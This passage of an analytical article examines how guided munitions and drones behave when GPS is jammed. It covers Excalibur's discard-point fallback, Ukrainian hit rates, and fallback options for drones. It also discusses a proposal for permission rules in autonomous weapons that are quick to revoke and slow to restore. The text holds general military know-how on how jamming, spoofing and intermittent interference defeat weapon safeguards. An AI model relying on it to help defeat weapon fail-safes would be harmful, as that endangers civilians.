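Requiring a weapon to stop an attack is easier than building one that can. An artillery shell can't turn back or wait for better information, and if it explodes wherever it lands, it hasn't stopped in any useful sense. The American Excalibur, a 155-millimetre shell that steers by GPS, has a fallback for this problem that its designers worked out about two decades ago. Ukraine has since fired the shells into heavy Russian jamming.

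### A shell with a safe place to land

Early plans for Excalibur included no such protection. *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, a 2003 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), warned that if jamming kept a shell from acquiring GPS, the shell would fly on unguided and its impact "may endanger friendly forces."

A year later, DOT&E described a solution. The crew aims the howitzer at a "safe to discard" point, where an unguided shell should not harm friendly troops or civilians. The shell flies unguided at first and tries to acquire GPS on the way. If it succeeds, small fins steer it to the target. If it fails, it continues to the discard point and does not detonate. The software proposes a default impact point, which the soldiers who calculate the aim examine, recomputing the mission if necessary, according to a 2007 Army briefing, *Excalibur XM982*.

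If an Excalibur shell's guidance doesn't work, its warhead stays inert and the howitzer's aim determines where the shell goes. This fallback needs no sensor, link or decision after launch. DOT&E's *XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectiles* describes an early trial of three shells. Two landed within 7 metres of the target, and the third failed to acquire GPS and flew to its preset fail-safe area.

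The discard point is really an area, because unguided shells scatter. At maximum range, half the shells of one ordinary 155-millimetre type land more than 267 metres from the target, according to Defense Media Network's *XM1156 Precision Guidance Kit Heads to Afghanistan*. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a circle containing 99 per cent of those shells has a radius of about 690 metres. Excalibur has a different shape and may scatter differently. But in 2006, after the Army had completed tests of the warhead's fail-safe, DOT&E's *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles* said it was still a challenge to get unguided shells to land in the predicted safe areas.

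If jamming begins near the target, after an Excalibur shell has acquired GPS, the shell continues on inertial navigation. This is reasonable if errors have little time to grow. With the instruments in the earlier example, the position error would be about 3 metres after 20 seconds and 35 metres after a minute. Excalibur's instruments may be better or worse, but the error will depend heavily on when the jamming starts.

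The Precision Guidance Kit, a GPS fuze that soldiers fit to ordinary shells, makes a further check about five seconds before impact, an Army manager told Defense Media Network. The kit predicts how far from the target the shell will land. If the predicted miss is within 150 metres, the shell will detonate; otherwise it lands without exploding. Newer kits have a selectable limit (Browne, 2022, *Army Upgrades Projectiles with Over 100,000 GPS Kits*).

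DOT&E found that the kit's median miss in tests was 10 metres, so a shell heading 150 metres wide of its target has almost certainly lost its guidance. At maximum range, about four in five ordinary shells would land at least that far away without guidance. The check should therefore catch most guidance failures, provided the kit's position estimate is accurate. If a spoofed signal makes an off-course shell appear to be on course, the predicted miss will be small and the shell will detonate.

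### Test results and war results

In January and February 2014, soldiers in Arizona tested Increment 1b, a cheaper and more reliable version of the Army's Excalibur shell. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* reported that the shell achieved the required accuracy with or without GPS jamming. The median miss for all shells was 2.0 metres, when up to 10 was allowed, and estimated reliability was 97 per cent, above the required 90.

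Ukrainian military assessments recorded a much worse result, with the share of shells that hit falling from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August. The Washington Post, citing confidential assessments it had obtained, reported a fall from more than 50 per cent to less than 10 per cent over several months. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that effectiveness had dropped from 70 to 6 per cent, citing research by RUSI's Jack Watling, according to Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says*. The sources differ more on the shells' initial performance than on their later performance.

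The later figures are also less certain. The research covered nearly 3,000 shells, according to The New York Times, but crews fired far fewer toward the end and nobody observed where many of them landed, according to the study. If the 6 per cent came from one hit in 17 observed shells, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 29 per cent, which would still be a large fall.

The cause of the fall in effectiveness is less clear. The Ukrainian assessments attributed it to GPS jamming. The Economist, in *Electronic warfare* (2023), thought it more likely that jammers were disrupting the radar fuze that tells the shell when to explode. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, The Washington Post reported, although some of them don't use GPS, so GPS jamming may explain only part of the problem.

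None of these accounts shows how many shells used their fallback. An observer watching the target would see no explosion there whether a shell had failed to acquire GPS and landed at its discard point, gone far off course on inertial navigation, or suffered a fuze failure. At a hit rate of 6 per cent, 94 of every 100 shells missed. That rate would be the same whether the 94 landed unexploded at points their crews had chosen or exploded elsewhere, although the results for people on the ground would be very different.

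Several things could explain the gap between the tests and the war. The median does not reflect the worst misses, since nearly half the shells could miss by any distance without changing it. The density of Russian jammers along the front may matter, because a shell jammed early in its flight has more time to drift or may never acquire GPS at all. DOT&E does not say where the jammers were in the Arizona test. The version of the shell may also matter, because the Army never intended the first version to resist jamming.

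Ukraine largely stopped using Excalibur, and the United States stopped supplying it. An Excalibur shell can cost as much as $100,000. At that price, each hit cost about $180,000 when 55 per cent of shells were hitting, and about $1.7 million when 6 per cent were.

### Bombs that keep going

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), the bomb kit described earlier, has a simpler fallback. If it loses GPS, it keeps steering toward the target on inertial navigation. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* concludes that jamming puts the bombs' accuracy at risk but does not stop them from working. Continuing to work is an advantage if the error stays near the advertised 30 metres. But according to the assessments The Washington Post obtained, within weeks of the first use in Ukraine in February 2023, bombs were missing by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres, which is up to 40 times the advertised error.

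Ukraine's Soviet-designed aircraft could not give the bombs the navigation data that the 30-metre figure depends on. Leaked American documents cited in *Electronic warfare* suggested that four of nine strikes may have missed because of jamming. The remedy was to ensure the bombs had a good GPS signal before release. The hit rate was then above 60 per cent for much of the year, although it fell to a low in July as Russia added countermeasures.

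The Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) combines an aircraft bomb with a rocket motor. Ukrainian officials said that nearly 90 per cent of the bombs hit when dropped from aircraft, but that the ground-launched version was ineffective by comparison. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, in remarks that experts took to be about the GLSDB, blamed jamming along with tactical and logistical problems. Reuters reported in *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) that by March 2025 the makers had made upgrades, including reinforced internal connections, and had test-fired 19 of the weapons. Testers therefore can't assume that a fallback that works from one launcher will work from another, even with the same bomb.

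### Five fallbacks for a drone

A drone can change course, wait or come back, so its designers have more options than the designers of a shell or a bomb, but most of these options depend on something that jamming may have removed.

| Fallback | What it needs under jamming | Danger it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Abort and disarm | A fuze that becomes safe without an outside signal, and empty ground below | An unexploded munition, perhaps in an unknown place |
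| Return | A position or at least a heading, and enough battery or fuel | An armed drone that reaches its own troops, or strays |
| Loiter | Battery or fuel, and a way to hold its place in the wind | Drift out of the permitted area; information that gets older |
| Continue against a target already chosen | A clear view of the target until impact | A strike after the operator has cancelled, or on people who have just arrived |
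| Continue with full autonomy | Reliable position, timing and target recognition, all on board | A strike on something no person has looked at |

Aborting is the option closest to Excalibur's fallback, but it is harder for a drone. An Excalibur crew knows the discard point before firing, but a drone that switches off its motors falls close to where it is at that moment, and it may be unable to determine its position. Planners could get some of the same protection by choosing a route over empty ground, where the drone can come down safely at any point.

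A disarmed drone still contains explosives that can kill someone who picks it up or that enemy soldiers may reuse, so clearance teams have to find it first. Jamming already creates this problem for drones with no planned fallback. Jajcay's team lost 31 per cent of its sorties to enemy jamming, so a thousand such sorties could leave as many as 310 drones on the ground with their charges. Detonating in the air would avoid leaving explosives behind, but it is safe only if nobody is underneath.

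A jammed drone that returns toward its own side may soon recover its signal, because many jammers sit near the front line. A rough compass heading might be enough to guide it out of the jamming. If the jamming persists, inertial navigation alone won't get the drone home, because the instruments in the earlier example could be wrong by almost 19 kilometres after ten minutes. The drone must also turn back while it has enough fuel left, which rules out targets at the end of its range. Its own troops then have to recognise a silent, possibly armed drone coming toward them.

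Loitering only postpones the choice, so it needs a time limit and a further fallback. If the drone can't tell where it is, the wind may also carry it out of its permitted area. A camera that keeps a landmark in view could prevent this.

VGI-9 drones now continue against a target that the pilot has already chosen. This is easiest to defend when the drone is a few seconds from impact and very little can change. Continuing with full autonomy relies most on the weapon's own sensors when the fewest of them are working. The American rule requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to terminate the engagement or obtain operator input, which excludes both options.

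Designers can combine the fallbacks. A drone might loiter for two minutes, turn for home if the signal has not returned, and disarm when its battery reaches a reserve level. The last step has to work with only the fuze and either a timer or a battery gauge, because everything else may have failed by then.

### Quick to lose permission, slow to regain it

A fallback also needs a rule for when it ends, which is the focus of Oktenli's August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, cited earlier on lost links. The article is an independent researcher's argument, not US policy, though Oktenli maintains that existing policy is compatible with it. He starts from a weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out without new human input. Commanders hold the legal authority to attack, and the permission state is only an engineering setting that puts their decision into effect.

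If one clean signal is enough to restore permission, a weapon can switch rapidly between being allowed and forbidden to attack, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. Engineers avoid similar problems with hysteresis, in which a system needs a stronger signal to switch on than to stay on. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20.

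Oktenli's process has four parts. Developers first list the evidence each type of action requires. A weapon might need a working camera to observe, but to attack it might also need an identified target, a reliable position and a current operator status. Lawyers and testers would review this list before anyone fields the weapon.

Developers then write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. A weapon loses permission immediately and regains it only after lasting evidence, independent confirmation or new input from the operator. The mission determines which of these to require, and Oktenli deliberately does not propose one waiting time for all weapons.

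The restored permission also depends on the evidence that justified it, so it no longer applies if the position estimate, the target track, the version of the recognition software or the policy in force changes before the attack. This rule is sensible but needs more detail than the article gives. Oktenli also includes the sensor frame in the list, and a camera produces a new frame many times a second. Read literally, the rule would cancel every permission almost immediately, so developers would need to define how large a change matters.

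Finally, testers attack the recovery rule. They already check whether jamming, spoofing and decoys can fool the recognition software, and Oktenli wants them to also plot the weapon's permissions over time during the attack. The plot would show whether permission ended when it should have, whether it came back too early, and whether intermittent interference switched it on and off. Testers would also look for old evidence that survived a software update. DoD Manual 5000.101 already calls for tests in degraded states and against electronic attack, but Oktenli finds that the Pentagon has not yet made the permission state a standard measurement. His article reports no trials of the process.

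### A jammer that switches on and off

Suppose a jammer interrupts a weapon's position signal three times, for 20 seconds each time, with 3-second gaps, and then stops. A version of the weapon that regains permission to attack as soon as it receives a valid position could do so during each gap. A version that requires 10 seconds of uninterrupted valid positions can't regain permission until after the jamming stops.

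| Time since jamming began | Position signal | Permission with instant recovery | Permission with a 10-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 seconds | Jammed | No | No |
| 20–23 seconds | Received | Yes | No |
| 23–43 seconds | Jammed | No | No |
| 43–46 seconds | Received | Yes | No |
| 46–66 seconds | Jammed | No | No |
| 66–76 seconds | Received | Yes | No |
| After 76 seconds | Received | Yes | Yes |

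With instant recovery, the weapon could begin an attack in either of the 3-second gaps. If the opponent sent a false position during a gap, placing the weapon inside its area, that would also be enough to restore permission. With the 10-second wait, a signal that brief would not restore permission.

If the weapon starts a 4-second final approach at the beginning of a gap, the jamming returns a second before impact. The rule then requires it to stop, but at 100 kilometres per hour it is only 28 metres from the target. It probably couldn't turn away, though it might be able to keep its charge from exploding. Withdrawing permission immediately therefore works only if the weapon still has time to respond, and designers need to know the last moment at which each weapon can abort.

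The 10-second wait does not help if the opponent can maintain a consistent false position for longer than that. A longer wait would take the opponent more effort to defeat, but the signal could still be false. The weapon would need independent confirmation, such as a match between its camera picture and a map.

The wait also reduces the amount of jamming an opponent needs. Suppose the jammer transmits for 1 second in every 10. If the weapon recovers instantly, it loses permission for about a tenth of the time. If it must first go 10 seconds without interference, it never regains permission, because the gaps between transmissions last only 9 seconds. Oktenli observes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate, but treats this mainly as a reason to delay recovery. A badly chosen delay would make intermittent jamming more effective.

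A less rigid rule, such as requiring valid positions for at least 10 of the last 15 seconds, could reduce the problem. A 1-second interruption every 10 seconds would then remove permission only while it lasted. The 3-second gaps in the table would still be too short to restore permission. The drawback is that some brief interruptions would no longer trigger a full wait, so the weapon would also have to check that its position agrees with the one from before the interruption.

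### Does the rule protect the enemy?

The main objection, which also applies to leases, is that a jammer beside a headquarters would protect it from attack. Oktenli again replies that the weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the missing evidence. It could still follow a target or relay data, for example. It might also attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other types would require new confirmation from outside.

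The reply is partly convincing. A powerful jammer is easy to detect, so a drone that can still observe and relay is useful. Ukrainian forces sometimes send drones against known jammers before firing HIMARS rockets, and officials told The Washington Post that this has worked in some cases. If an observing drone helps find the jammer, the sanctuary may not last long. But the drone has to get its information out, possibly through the same jamming, and it can't attack the headquarters in the meantime.

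Excalibur's record partly supports the objection. Ukrainian crews stopped using the shells once too few were hitting, which made potential targets safer without Russia having to destroy the shells or the howitzers. The Pentagon's acquisition chief said that soldiers in such a fight will try a weapon three times and then throw it aside. They may also abandon a weapon that often stops, even if it stops for good reasons.

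Stopping a precise weapon doesn't always reduce the total harm, because an army may replace it with a cruder one. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked for M26 rockets, which are unguided and scatter small bomblets over a wide area. They have no guidance to jam and can hit a target even when the shot is imprecise. But they also put a wider area at risk, and bomblets that fail to explode remain dangerous for years. Ukraine asked for them because jamming had made its HIMARS rockets less accurate, not because of fail-safes, but the request still shows how an army can turn to a cruder weapon when a precise one becomes less useful.

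In Oktenli's favour, continuing did not restore the lost accuracy either. Excalibur's designers let it continue on inertial navigation when jamming began near the target, and JDAM bombs continued whenever they lost GPS. Some of those bombs landed more than a kilometre from their targets. Looser rules would have led more weapons to explode, but there is no evidence that many more would have hit their targets.

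The improvements came mostly from better information and equipment. JDAM bombs did better once they had a good GPS signal before release. Ukrainian officials said the British Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which matches the terrain to a stored map. Both cases suggest that giving the weapon evidence the jammer can't remove is the way to shrink a sanctuary.

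Neither side can settle the argument with Excalibur's hit rate, because nobody has published how many shells landed at their discard points. If most did, the fail-safe worked as intended, but the shell was still useless against jammed targets. If few did, most misses had other causes, and the fail-safe did Ukraine very little harm.

### Near civilians, in defence and at sea

The best fallback depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the probability that the weapon's conditions hold, *L* the loss if it stops a valid attack, and *H* the harm if it attacks outside its conditions. Continuing has the better expected result only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means that

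*p* > *H*/(*H* + *L*).

If the harm would be 50 times the loss, the weapon should continue only when *p* is above 98 per cent. If the two are equal, *p* only has to be above 50 per cent. Planners have to estimate these values before launch, and *p* is especially uncertain when an opponent is choosing what the sensors receive. The calculation can't justify an unlawful attack, however valuable the target.

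Near civilians, *H* is large, so the weapon should stop early and regain permission slowly. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, from June 2026, Oktenli proposes that a loitering weapon near protected civilian infrastructure should need a person's explicit authorisation for each strike, and should abort if that doesn't arrive within a set time. Jamming would often block the authorisation and so prevent the attack. Stopping also has to be safe, since a drone that disarms above a crowded street would still fall on the people below. It may be better for the drone to fly to empty ground first, but it would need to know its position or recognise a landmark to do so.

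If a system that defends a ship or base from missiles stops, the people it protects may die. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 3 kilometres in 10 seconds, and a wait that long could use up most of the time available to shoot it down. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive system under mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a loitering weapon. The defensive system can also depend less on outside signals, because its own radar measures an incoming object's speed and course relative to the ship or base. Losing GPS therefore need not affect the decision to fire. The system could keep permission to fire at fast objects coming straight toward it but lose permission to fire at anything slower or farther away, which might be a friendly or civilian aircraft.

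An empty area of sea makes several fallbacks easier. A disarmed weapon sinks where few people are likely to find it, and there are no houses to hit if its position is wrong. Continuing also does less harm if planners know there are no other ships within the weapon's reach. But a merchant ship moving at 20 knots covers about 6 kilometres in ten minutes, so an area that was empty at launch may not be empty when the weapon attacks. A weapon that loses its position will also find it harder to recover at sea than over land, because open water has no features to match to a map. A short time limit, after which the weapon disarms and sinks, needs neither a position nor a link.
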